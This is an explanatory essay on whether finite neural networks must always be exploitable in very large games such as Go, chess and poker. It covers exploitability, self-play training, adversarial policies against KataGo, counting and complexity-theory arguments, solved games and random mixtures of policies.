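# Whether finite neural networks must always leave exploitable gaps in very large games

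## Games, policies and exploitability

A neural network that plays Go, chess or poker computes its moves from a fixed set of stored numbers, but the game can present it with more positions than any computer could list. In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much more it loses to the opponent best suited to beating it than perfect play would lose. There are several arguments that a network of finite size can never reach zero exploitability in a very large game.

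### Games and their size

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the two players' scores always add up to zero. Chess and Go are both examples. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, also classes them as turn-based games of perfect information, meaning that players move in sequence and both can see everything relevant. Two-player poker is zero-sum too, but each player has cards the other cannot see.

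A position, or state, is everything about the game at one moment that matters for what follows. This is usually more than what is on the board. In chess, it also includes whose turn it is, which castling moves remain available and whether a pawn can capture en passant (Gourion, 2021, *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams without promotion*). In Go, many rule sets forbid any move that recreates an earlier board, so a move's legality can depend on the whole history of the game, and a strict definition of the position has to include that history. The usual counts of Go positions ignore this and count only boards.

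A game tree starts from the opening position, its root, and branches for every legal move, then for every reply, and so on until each game ends. Every path from the root to a tip is one complete game. The tree is much larger than the set of positions because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has 5,478 positions but 255,168 possible games.

For chess, with about 35 legal moves in a typical position, Plaat gives 10⁴⁷ positions. That is probably too high, since Gourion cites a proven upper bound of about 1.78 × 10⁴⁶. Gourion also cites an estimate of about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ by John Tromp, who generated a million random positions and checked how many were legal. Go has about 250 moves in a typical position, and its positions are easier to count because the rule for legality is simple. Every connected string of stones of one colour must have an empty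 point next to it. On a two-by-two board, 57 of the 81 possible arrangements are legal. On the full board of 361 points, about 1.2% are legal, or roughly 2.09 × 10¹⁷⁰. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, computed the exact number.

### Policies, networks and the AlphaZero recipe

A policy is a rule that gives a move, or probabilities over moves, for every position. In poker the rule can use only what the player has observed, which is their own cards, the cards on the table and the betting so far. A policy for tic-tac-toe can be written as a table with 5,478 rows, one for each position. Go has far too many positions for a table, so programs use a function approximator, which is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that computes an answer for any position. In current programs the formula is a neural network, a stack of layers in which each layer takes weighted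 sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The weights are the parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on a set of examples.

A network uses the same weights for every position, so correcting its output on one position also changes its output on others. This sharing lets the network play sensibly in positions that never came up in training, but it also means that no one has checked the great majority of its answers.

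The standard way to train such a network comes from AlphaZero, a program built at the company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from nothing but the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where s is the position, θ stands for all the parameters, p lists a probability for each move, and v estimates the final result on the scale from −1 to +1.

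Before each move, the program runs a look-ahead search rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. Each simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree, favoring moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried, that have high probability under p, and that have led to good values so far. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network supplies a value, and the search averages that value into every move along the path. After a set number of simulations (Go programmers call this number "visits"), the program picks its move according to how often the search visited each option. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) compares the network to a human player's intuition and the search to working out in one's head what would happen next.

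The training data come from self-play. Starting with random parameters, the program plays both sides of a great many games, and for each position it records the search's visit frequencies, here written q, and the eventual outcome z. Training then adjusts θ to reduce

(z − v)² − q · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search preferred, and the third discourages very large weights. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better training targets. The opponent is always as strong as the learner, so the difficulty rises at a suitable pace. In chess, the trained program lost none of 100 games to Stockfish, a champion conventional engine, while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

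In a match, the policy is the network together with its search. The same network is a different and usually stronger policy with 4,000 visits than without search, when p alone chooses the move.

### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

Write v₁(π₁, π₂) for player 1's average payoff when player 1 follows the policy π₁ and player 2 follows π₂. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the standard definitions, beginning with the value of the game:

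V = max over π₁ of [min over π₂ of v₁(π₁, π₂)] = min over π₂ of [max over π₁ of v₁(π₁, π₂)]

In the left-hand expression, player 1 commits to a policy and player 2 then picks the most damaging reply. In the right-hand expression, player 2 commits first and player 1 replies. The two values are equal in any finite two-player zero-sum game whose players remember what they have observed, so a player with an optimal policy loses nothing if the opponent knows it in advance.

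An equilibrium policy for player 1 is one that guarantees the value against everybody: v₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ V for every π₂. The best response to a given π₁ is the policy π₂ that makes v₁(π₁, π₂) as small as possible. Exploitability is the gap between the guarantee and this worst case:

exploitability of π₁ = V − min over π₂ of v₁(π₁, π₂)

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π₁ is an equilibrium policy. Nobody knows V for chess or for Go on the full board, but calculating the exploitability of a player who takes each side half the time does not require V, because the two sides' values, V and −V, cancel. That player's exploitability is the average of what best responses win against it from the two sides.

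Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to do by hand. A win pays +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The equilibrium policy plays each move with probability 1/3, and V is 0. Suppose a player leans slightly towards rock, with probabilities

rock 1/3 + d, paper 1/3, scissors 1/3 − d

for some d between 0 and 1/3. An opponent who always plays paper wins with probability 1/3 + d, when paper meets rock, and loses with probability 1/3 − d, when it meets scissors. The average gain is (1/3 + d) − (1/3 − d) = 2d per game. An opponent who always plays rock, or always plays scissors, loses d per game. Always-paper is therefore the best response and the exploitability is 2d. With d = 0.01 the leaning player gives up two points in every hundred games, so here a small error in the probabilities costs only a small amount.

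An equilibrium policy may not take full advantage of a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, as Timbers and colleagues point out, it only ties on average against someone who always plays rock, although always playing paper would win every time. Head-to-head results can therefore be a poor guide to exploitability. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, Timbers and colleagues matched a near-equilibrium policy against a weak learned agent. The near-equilibrium policy won, but only by about 30% as much as a best response would have.

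Chess and Go games end only in a win, a loss or sometimes a draw, so exploitability can hide large differences in strength. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because both lose every game to their best response. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs to find the winning line.

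### Why exploitability is hard to measure

Finding a best response to a policy requires following the moves the policy actually plays at its own turns and every legal move at the opponent's turns. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) defines a proof that one side wins a game of Go in a similar way, with one move wherever the winner is to play and all legal moves wherever the loser is. At 250 replies a turn, a Go policy that never randomises faces about 10²⁴ different lines after only ten moves by the opponent. Merging lines that reach the same position helps, but there are still too many positions to search. Timbers and colleagues call the exact calculation barely feasible for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, which has around 10¹⁴ decision points. The no-limit form has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points.

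The practical substitute for computing a best response is to train an adversary, an agent that learns only to beat one fixed victim. Because the victim's policy is fixed, it is part of the environment, and the adversary faces an ordinary one-player learning problem. The victim's payoff against the trained policy π₂ is at least as high as against the true best response, so V − v₁(π₁, π₂) is a lower bound on the exploitability of π₁. If an adversary wins 97% of its games of Go, taking each colour equally often, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.94 on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

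How far such an estimate falls below the true exploitability depends on the method. Timbers and colleagues tested theirs on simple poker policies whose exact exploitability can be calculated. Against a policy that always calls, their learned adversary won 69% of the maximum, while an older technique built on poker-specific rules won 99%. Against a policy that plays at random, the learned adversary won 99% and the older technique 65%. In chess, their adversary learned to beat a network from an early stage of training but found no way to beat later versions. They think this is probably because it never won a game it could learn from, so the true exploitability of those versions remains unknown.

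### Three arguments for a permanent gap

KataGo is an open-source Go program, trained with a refined version of the AlphaZero method, that plays far better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs can beat the adversary. They had expected to find a weakness, reasoning that "the victim must have weak spots" because optimal play in Go is intractable, but that inference needs an argument.

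The capacity argument is that a network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only a limited range of policies, none of which is right in all of Go's roughly 10¹⁷⁰ positions, so mistakes remain for an opponent to find. The coverage argument is that a program that learns by self-play trains mostly on positions it reaches itself, so an opponent can steer the game to other positions, where training has not corrected its mistakes. The high-dimension argument is that any network whose input has very many components, including one that takes a Go board as input, has adversarial examples, which are inputs very close to ones it handles correctly but on which its output is wrong.

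## What it means to say a gap always remains

Someone who says that a neural network will always have weaknesses in Go could be making any of four claims:

1. The policy makes a mistake in at least one legal position.
2. Some opponent can beat the policy from the starting position when perfect play would not lose, so its exploitability is above zero.
3. An adversary with a realistic amount of computing power can find a line of play that beats it.
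4. The weakness remains however large the network becomes.

If an adversary finds a winning line against a policy, the policy is exploitable. In a game of perfect information, an exploitable policy must also make a mistake somewhere, because a player who never lowers the value of the position cannot finish with less than the value of the game. Neither converse holds. A policy is not exploitable if it makes mistakes only in positions that no opponent can bring about, and a policy can be exploitable without anyone having a practical way to find a winning line.

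A Go program could play perfectly unless its opponent's first 20 moves follow one particular sequence, in which case it resigns. With about 250 choices a turn, there are roughly 10⁴⁸ such sequences, so an opponent who could learn only by playing against the program would almost certainly never find the right one. The program's exploitability would still be the highest possible.

Any of the other claims can be made about networks of every size. "Every network makes some mistake, whatever its size" is much weaker than "an attacker with ordinary hardware can beat every network, whatever its size".

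### Every finite game has a perfect table

Taken literally, the claim that every network has a weakness, whatever its size, is false. Chess and Go are finite if the rules forbid repetition or end long games in a draw, and every finite game of perfect information has a complete table of best moves. Retrograde analysis builds this table by starting from finished positions, whose results are known, and working backwards. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and a draw otherwise. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (Gévay, 2014) describes this as the standard way to compute the value of every position in a game.

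A table like this is already a neural network. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, gives the weights. Write a position as a string x of n zeros and ones, and let s be the position that one unit of the network should recognise. If s contains z zeros, the unit computes

max(0, x · (2s − 1) + z − (n − 1))

The result is 1 when x and s are identical and 0 for every other input. For example, if s is 101, the three weights are +1, −1 and +1, z is 1 and n − 1 is 2. The input 101 gives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, while the input 111 gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. A second layer connects each unit to the best move in its position. With one unit per position, the network plays perfectly everywhere. Garrido Merchán built such networks for two chess endgames, king and rook against king (175,168 positions) and king and queen against king (144,508).

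For Go the same construction needs at least 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ units, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the table only sets an upper limit on the size a perfect network needs, and a much smaller one may exist. Instead of training a network, Garrido Merchán had a language model write all the weights for one that plays Connect Four on a board of four columns and five rows, where three in a row wins. The network has 62,363 parameters, and an exhaustive check found that it achieves the best possible result from all 104,399 unfinished positions. It chooses most of its moves by general tactical rules and has separate entries for only the 751 positions where an exhaustive search had shown that the rules fail. The smallest possible size of a perfect network depends on the game, and nobody knows what it is for Go.

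### The order of the quantifiers

Logicians call phrases such as "for every" and "there is" quantifiers, and swapping two of them can turn a true sentence into a false one. For every whole number there is a larger one, but there is no whole number larger than all the others. The claim about networks and games has the same two forms:

- **Game first:** there is a finite game such that, for every size N, every network with N parameters is exploitable in it.
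- **Network first:** for every size N, there is a finite game such that every network with N parameters is exploitable in it.

The perfect table refutes the game-first version. Whatever the game, a network big enough to hold its table has no weakness.

The network-first version is true, by a counting argument. Suppose the opponent writes down a string of n zeros and ones, the player answers yes or no, and the player wins if the answer agrees with a rule that both sides know in advance. There are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules, but a fixed network design with N parameters of 32 bits each allows at most 2^(32N) different networks. When 2ⁿ is greater than 32N, there are more rules than networks, so at least one rule has no network that follows it on every string. In the game with that rule, a perfect player always wins, but every network of that design answers some string wrongly, and an opponent who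 chooses that string beats it. For a network with a billion parameters, strings of 35 digits are long enough. However, the rule may be a lookup table without any pattern, and the proof gives no reason to think that good play in Go is like that.

The claim therefore needs some limit if it is to be both true and interesting. It can fix the game, such as Go on the full board, and cover only networks small enough to build. Or it can fix the network and let the game grow, with larger boards or more heaps of counters.

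A third option is to change "every network" to "every network that a certain kind of training produces". The perfect table is one possible setting of the weights, but self-play training is not guaranteed to reach it. So someone could accept everything said above about tables and still hold that self-play leaves a gap at every size.

### Perfect from the start, or perfect everywhere

*Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, by Bowling, Burch and colleagues, gives the usual definitions of weak and strong solutions, which come from the computer scientist Victor Allis. A weak solution is a strategy for each player that secures at least the value of the game from the starting position. A strong solution does the same from every legal position. Both must run on reasonable resources, which excludes the imaginary table for Go. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) lists checkers and Othello among the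 weakly solved games. A weak solution has an exploitability of zero, even if it has no sensible move for positions it never reaches.

A perfect player may reach only a small fraction of a game's positions. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, fixed one best move for a perfect player in each position, let the opponent play anything, and counted the positions that could come up with the perfect player going first or second. On the standard Connect Four board there are 49 possible positions after two discs, but only 13 of them can occur in such a game. When the perfect player goes first, it opens in the centre and the opponent has seven replies. When it goes second, the opponent has seven openings and the perfect player has one reply to each. These two sets of seven positions have one in common, which makes 13 in total.

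Legal play in Connect Four can reach 4.53 trillion positions, but only 342 million of them can occur against the perfect player. A program that makes the perfect player's moves in those positions could choose its moves at random in the other 99.99%, and no opponent could exploit it. For Othello on a six-by-six board, Takizawa found 97 million such positions, compared with more than 4.47 trillion reachable ones. The larger count is incomplete because storage ran out after the positions with 25 discs.

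Proving that the moves are right takes more work than playing them. For Othello, the proof needed almost 43 billion additional positions. A network could therefore be unexploitable in a large game without anyone being able to confirm it.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, apply the same distinction to programs that learn by self-play. A "champion" gets the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position. An "expert" finds the best move in any legal position that can arise. They compare the champion to a fighter who is hopeless in the jungle but can always force the fight onto the savanna. Even a program as strong as KataGo is not a champion, because the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained beats it from the empty board.

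Zhou and Riis illustrate the difference with Nim, in which two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Their starting position has one heap of 2 counters and many heaps of 1, for example a hundred.

When all the heaps have size 1, each turn removes exactly one heap, so the player to move wins if the number of heaps is odd and loses if it is even. The first player therefore wants to leave an even number of single counters. There are three kinds of opening move:

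- Taking both counters from the heap of 2 leaves a hundred heaps of 1, which wins.
- Taking one counter from the heap of 2 leaves 101 heaps of 1, which loses.
- Taking one of the single counters leaves the heap of 2 and 99 heaps of 1. The opponent can then take one counter from the heap of 2, leaving a hundred heaps of 1, so this also loses.

After the winning move, neither player has a real choice for the rest of the game. A policy that has memorised this one move always wins when it goes first, so its exploitability is zero. When it goes second, its exploitability is also zero whatever it does, because perfect play would lose too.

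An expert also has to play correctly when the heap of 2 remains and some of the single counters have gone. The winning move is to take both counters from the heap of 2 if the number of single counters left is even, and to take one if it is odd. Each of the hundred small heaps can be present or gone, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 10³⁰. Adding or removing any one small heap changes the right answer, so a policy given only the heaps must compute whether their number is odd or even. Zhou and Riis expect a network to learn the opening move quickly through self-play, but not this odd-or-even calculation.

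A policy that always takes both counters from the heap of 2 is wrong in exactly half of these positions, roughly 6 × 10²⁹ of them, but its exploitability is zero. An opponent can lead it into a mistake only by moving first, and an opponent who moves first can force a win anyway.

The winner in this Nim position can end the complications with a single move. In Go, the opponent usually has hundreds of moves to choose from, and no known way of playing keeps the game in familiar positions. Zhou and Riis think it plausible, though they do not prove it, that in some games a player cannot become a champion without also becoming an expert.

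### Exactly zero and nearly zero

A network for a win-or-lose game can estimate values inaccurately and still play perfectly. Suppose a player has three legal moves whose true values are +1, +1 and −1, and the network estimates them at 0.3, 0.6 and −0.2. The estimates are off by 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, but the move with the highest estimate is still a winning move. If every estimate is less than 1 away from the true value, winning moves get positive estimates and losing moves get negative ones, so the program always chooses correctly. If the game also has draws, the errors must stay below 1/2 to guarantee this.

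The program does not need to find the quickest win either. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game against the conventional engine Stockfish in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the AlphaZero method, missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions. A slower win, if one was available, would have been worth just as much, though a chess player would call the miss a serious oversight.

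In a game without draws, an error that changes the result turns a win into a loss. If a program never randomises, either it wins from its winning seat against everyone, or some opponent can beat it there every time. Its exploitability, averaged over the two seats, is therefore either 0 or 1.

Poker and rock-paper-scissors are different because perfect play in them requires particular probabilities. A rock-paper-scissors player who shifts a probability of d from scissors to rock loses an average of 2d per game to the best response, so the exploitability is zero only if d is zero. A table could hold the right probabilities, but training moves a network's weights in small steps and usually stops close to the right probabilities without reaching them. Such a network will therefore almost always be exploitable, so it is more useful to ask how much it loses.

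Bowling and colleagues worked out when the loss becomes too small to matter in heads-up limit hold'em, a form of two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. They imagined someone who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and who always plays the best response. That comes to 61,320,000 games. They measure winnings in big blinds, the basic unit of stakes. The result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so over a lifetime luck has a standard deviation of

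5 × √61,320,000 ≈ 39,000 big blinds.

The strategy that Bowling and colleagues computed, which is a table and not a neural network, has an exploitability of 0.000986 big blinds per game. With perfect play against it, the lifelong opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, which is only about 1.5 standard deviations above zero, and would have roughly a 6% chance of ending a lifetime of poker behind. Bowling and colleagues count a game as "essentially" solved when that chance is at least 5%, which corresponds to an exploitability of about 0.001.

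For games like poker, the claim that a gap always remains should mean that exploitability stays above a specified amount large enough to matter.

### What each argument would prove

The capacity argument would show only that the network makes mistakes. These may all be harmless, like those of the Nim policy that always takes both counters. To show that the network is exploitable, the argument must also establish that an opponent can reach a mistake that changes the result.

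The coverage argument accounts for how the opponent reaches the mistake, and it does not depend on the network being small. It is about what self-play produces, so the existence of a perfect table does not refute it.

The high-dimension argument matters in a game only if the adversarial examples are legal positions that an opponent can bring about. The argument cannot apply to every network, because the perfect table has no wrong answers. It needs a premise that excludes the table, such as that the network makes at least a small proportion of errors.

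The table below gives what each argument would prove if all its premises held.

| Argument | Mistake in some legal position | Beatable from the start | Beatable on a realistic budget | True at every network size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Yes | Only if an opponent can reach a mistake that changes the result | No | No, only below the size of the smallest perfect network |
| Coverage | Yes | Yes | Only if the neglected positions are easy to find | Yes, for networks trained by self-play |
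| High-dimension | Yes, if the altered inputs are legal positions | Only if an opponent can reach those positions and the mistake changes the result | Only if a search for them is cheap | Yes, for networks that make some errors to begin with |

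## The capacity argument: more positions than parameters

The capacity argument compares the size of a network with the size of a game. Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. A network with W weights of k bits each can produce at most 2^(kW) different policies.
2. A game with S positions and A legal moves in each has A^S different policies, and in Go this number is vastly larger.
3. Therefore no setting of the weights gives an unexploitable policy.
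4. Therefore some opponent can beat the network, however it was trained.

Counting positions and parameters is simple arithmetic, and the argument's last step follows from the definition of exploitability. The weak point is the inference from these counts to the claim that the network cannot represent any unexploitable policy.

### The count for Go

A weight of k bits can take 2^k values, so a network with W such weights has 2^(kW) possible settings. Each setting determines a policy, but different settings may produce the same moves, so there may be fewer distinct policies than settings. With 100 million weights of 32 bits, the upper limit is 2^3,200,000,000 policies, a number with about 960 million digits.

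A policy that never randomises picks one of A moves in each of S positions, so there are A^S such policies. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal boards and 250 moves in each, so the number of policies has about 5 × 10¹⁷⁰ digits. A network design can represent all of them only if kW, the number of bits in its weights, is at least S · log₂A. At 32 bits per weight, that requires about 5 × 10¹⁶⁹ weights.

Adding search hardly changes the comparison. If the operator can choose any number of visits up to a million, the same weights give up to a million different policies, but this only raises the exponent in the limit from 3,200,000,000 to about 3,200,000,020.

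### What the count leaves open

The count proves that almost all Go policies cannot be represented by any network that anyone could build. But almost all Go policies are also terrible, and the count doesn't show whether a network could represent the good ones.

For comparison, there are 10^1,000,000 strings of a million digits, and computer programs of at most a thousand characters can print only a minute fraction of them. Yet a program that short can print the first million digits of pi.

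Perfect play in Go also has a short description. Code for retrograde analysis fits on a few pages and, given enough time and memory, would produce a perfect policy for the full board. An argument that only counts descriptions therefore cannot rule out perfect play.

A network is limited by time, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each position and then produces an output. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports that the network in ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, has roughly 20 million parameters and uses about 2 billion operations per position. A better capacity argument would have to show that no calculation of that length gives the right move in every position.

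Computer scientists study this kind of question with Boolean circuits. A circuit is made of gates that each compute a simple function of two bits, and its size is the number of gates. A network of moderate size can be turned into a circuit of moderate size, because multiplying and adding stored numbers takes a limited number of gates. In *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic*, Stockmeyer and Meyer (2002) describe a counting argument that Claude Shannon applied to circuits in 1949. By this argument, nearly all yes-or-no functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates, which is about 10²⁸ gates for 100 bits.

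But for specific problems the proofs are far weaker. Stockmeyer and Meyer report that for problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check, the best lower bounds known in 2002 were at most 3n gates for n input bits, or 300 gates for 100 bits. For half a century theorists had known that nearly every function is enormously hard to compute, but they couldn't prove it for the particular functions they cared about. The capacity argument likewise doesn't prove that Go is one of the hard functions.

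### Perfect play on boards of every size

A stronger version of the argument comes from complexity theory. It concerns what a network has to compute rather than the number of possible policies, and it applies to Go on an n-by-n board as n grows.

Wolfe reports in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* that J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that Go under Japanese rules is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows at most exponentially with the length of the input. "Complete" means that Go is in the class and is as hard as anything in it, because a computer can quickly translate any EXPTIME question into a Go position where one side can force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

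Suppose the number of weights a network needs to evaluate every position correctly on an n×n Go board grew no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰. Then every EXPTIME problem would have polynomial-size circuits, because each instance could be translated into a Go position and evaluated by the network.

Albert Meyer proved that if every EXPTIME problem has polynomial-size circuits, then EXPTIME equals a class called Σ₂ (Sigma-2). A problem is in Σ₂ if it has the form "is there a short x such that, for every short y, a quick check of x and y succeeds?" Richard Karp and Richard Lipton first stated the theorem in print in 1980 and credited it to Meyer, who had written no paper on it. Lipton returned to the result in *P=NP* (2017).

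To prove this, consider a machine M that runs for an exponentially long time on some input, and write its run as a table with one row per time step and one column per memory cell. Finding any single entry is an EXPTIME problem, since one can run M up to that step. So if EXPTIME problems have small circuits, one small circuit C can compute any entry. M then answers yes exactly when there is a small circuit C such that, for every entry, C's value agrees with the neighboring entries one step earlier, the first row matches the input, and the last row contains a yes. This condition has the Σ₂ form, and checking it replaces the exponentially long computation.

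The stronger capacity argument is that, unless EXPTIME equals Σ₂, networks that judge generalised Go perfectly must grow faster than any polynomial. Most complexity theorists would find that equality very surprising, but nobody has refuted it.

Lipton's post connects P = NP to limits on small circuits. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and so is every Σ₂ problem. Some EXPTIME problems provably are not quick to solve, so EXPTIME could not equal Σ₂, and by Meyer's theorem it could not have polynomial-size circuits. A proof of P = NP, which most people would see as good news for computing, would therefore also show that no family of polynomial-size networks judges generalised Go correctly.

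### Why this does not settle the 19-by-19 board

Robson's result depends on the Japanese rules, which forbid only an immediate return to the previous board and so allow very long cycles. His proof fails under rules that forbid every repeated board, and for those rules theorists have long known only that Go is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it may be smaller than EXPTIME.

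The hardness also concerns arbitrary positions. *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard*, by Lichtenstein and Sipser, proves the PSPACE result for the problem of deciding who wins from any given position on an n-by-n board. Proofs of this kind build positions that encode a logical puzzle, and a player who starts from the empty board and plays well may never meet one. In Zhou and Riis's terms, the theorem is about the expert, who must be right in every position, so a network of modest size could still be a champion.

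The capacity argument's largest gap is that theorems about growth don't give the network size needed for any particular board. Stockmeyer and Meyer note that any exponential bound cⁿ may become impractical only for very long inputs if c is barely above 1. On a board of 361 points, a perfect network would need around 10¹⁰⁸ units if the necessary size grew like 2ⁿ, where n is the number of points, but only about 36 if it grew like 1.01ⁿ. Both rates are exponential and compatible with EXPTIME-completeness.

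Stockmeyer and Meyer proved a concrete lower bound on circuit size for a formal logic about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers. Any circuit that correctly decides the truth of sentences of up to 610 characters in this logic must contain more than 10¹²⁵ gates. Even if each gate were as small as a proton, the circuit would not fit in the known universe. In 2002, they knew of no other result of this kind. Proving that a network with a billion weights cannot play Go perfectly on the full board would require a similar bound for Go, and nobody has one.

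### A winning player needs one good move per turn

The count of Go policies also exaggerates what a player has to know. To win from the starting position, a policy needs only one good move in each position that the opponent's replies can lead to. In a game with b moves per turn that lasts d turns, the full tree has b^d lines of play, but only about b^(d/2) of them are possible once one player's policy is fixed.

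Suppose a game has four turns with three possible moves on each. The full tree has 3⁴ = 81 lines. If the first player follows a fixed policy, only the opponent's two turns branch, which leaves 3² = 9 lines. The first player has to know one opening and one answer to each of the three possible replies, or four moves in total.

Proving that the policy is optimal takes about twice as many lines, because it requires a policy for each side: one that guarantees the first player at least the value of the game, and one that stops the first player from getting more. These two policies share a single line, so in the example the proof needs 9 + 9 − 1 = 17 lines. *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* (Knuth and Moore, 1975) shows that the standard search method for skipping unnecessary branches examines exactly this number of final positions when it tries the moves in the best order. For even d, the number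 is 2b^(d/2) − 1.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give upper limits on b and average lengths d for two games from their experiments. Pentago is played on a six-by-six board, and on each turn a player places a stone and rotates a quarter of the board. The row for Go uses a conventional round figure of 150 moves for the length of a game.

| Game | Moves per turn (b) | Length (d) | All lines, b^d | Lines against one fixed policy, b^(d/2) |
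|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 7 | 25.4 | 3 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Pentago | 288 | 16.8 | 2 × 10⁴¹ | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Go | 250 | 150 | 5 × 10³⁵⁹ | 7 × 10¹⁷⁹ |

This reply defeats the counting argument for Connect Four. Many lines lead to the same position, and Takizawa found that only 342 million of the game's trillions of positions can occur against a perfect player. Storing one of seven columns takes 3 bits, so the moves take about 10⁹ bits, plus a few more bits per position to find the right entry. A network of 100 million 32-bit weights contains 3.2 × 10⁹ bits, so counting cannot rule out an unexploitable Connect Four network of that size.

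For Go, the saving is far too small. The 7 × 10¹⁷⁹ lines in the table exceed the number of legal boards, so the fact that many lines reach the same board matters more than the halved exponent. If only the square root of the number of legal boards could occur against a perfect player, that would still be about 10⁸⁵ positions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The savings in Connect Four and six-by-six Othello are smaller than a square root would give. Connect Four has 4.53 trillion positions, and the square root of that is only about 2 million. A network that plays Go perfectly from the start of the game cannot store all its moves, so it must work them out using rules that cover enormous numbers of positions at once.

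### Good play may follow short rules

The main disagreement about capacity is whether such rules exist. They do in small games. Victor Allis solved Connect Four in 1988 with a set of strategic rules and a proof that the first player wins by applying them. More recently, the WeakC4 project combined rules of this type with a small stored tree. Random Chaos' news item *Connect 4 Weakly Solved in 150KB With Zero Runtime Search* reports that the program does no search and that its data take up about 150 kilobytes, nearly a hundred million times less than the 14 terabytes needed for an uncompressed table of every position. The 150-kilobyte figure is the project's own, reported second hand, but it is plausible given that 62,363 parameters were enough for Garrido Merchán's network on a smaller board.

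The evidence is mixed on whether general rules can cover Go. Human players describe much of the game with general principles, and a network trained on a tiny fraction of positions beats every human, which would be impossible if each position had to be learned separately. But the hardness theorems imply that no quick rule decides every position on every board, unless complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are equal. Wolfe proved that this holds even for endgames in which the board has split into separate areas that cannot affect one another, each with a small game tree. Strong players handle real endgames of this kind well, because the difficulty comes from combining a large number of areas and a board of 361 points has room for only a limited number.

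Nobody knows whether any perfect policy for the full board fits in a billion weights, and no current technique seems able to settle the question. Even if a short rule exists, it helps a network only if training finds it. In Nim, the rule fits in a few lines, but networks trained by self-play mostly fail to find it.

### Mixing policies against a limited set of opponents

Another reply is that, even if every network has weaknesses, a player can make them harder to exploit by choosing among several networks at random before each game. An adversary that has found a weakness in one network will then face that network only some of the time. If each of a hundred networks has a different weakness, a trick that works against only one of them wins about one game in a hundred.

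Lipton and Young (1994), in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved how many policies such a mixture needs. Ingo Althöfer found the result independently. Fix a set of policies that the player may use and a list of N opponents. Let v be the highest win rate that any random mixture of the allowed policies guarantees against everyone on the list. Then, for any margin e, there is a mixture of about

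k = ln N / (2e²)

policies, all equally likely, that wins at a rate of at least v − e against every opponent on the list.

Suppose we draw k policies at random from the best possible mixture, which may contain an enormous number of policies. Against any fixed opponent, their average win rate is expected to be at least v, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that it falls short of v by e or more is at most exp(−2ke²). With N opponents, the expected number who hold the average that low is at most N exp(−2ke²), which is less than 1 when k exceeds ln N / (2e²). Since the number of such opponents in any draw is a whole number, at least one draw must have none.

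Because the formula contains the logarithm of N, it copes with huge lists. Take every opponent that someone could write down in 10⁹ bits, which includes all networks of one fixed design with about 31 million weights of 32 bits. Then N is 2^(10⁹) and ln N is 6.9 × 10⁸. With e = 0.05, meaning five percentage points of win rate, 2e² is 0.005 and

k ≈ 6.9 × 10⁸ / 0.005 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹ policies.

Each extra bit in the opponents' descriptions requires another 139 policies, and halving the margin quadruples k. If each policy is a network of 100 million weights, the mixture takes up about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ bytes, or 55 million terabytes. Storing that much is impractical but physically possible, unlike storing a table for Go.

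The guarantee is limited because v is the value of a restricted game, in which both sides may use only the listed policies, and it can be far below the value of real Go. If some opponent on the list beats every allowed network, v is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Mixing helps only if the networks have different weaknesses.

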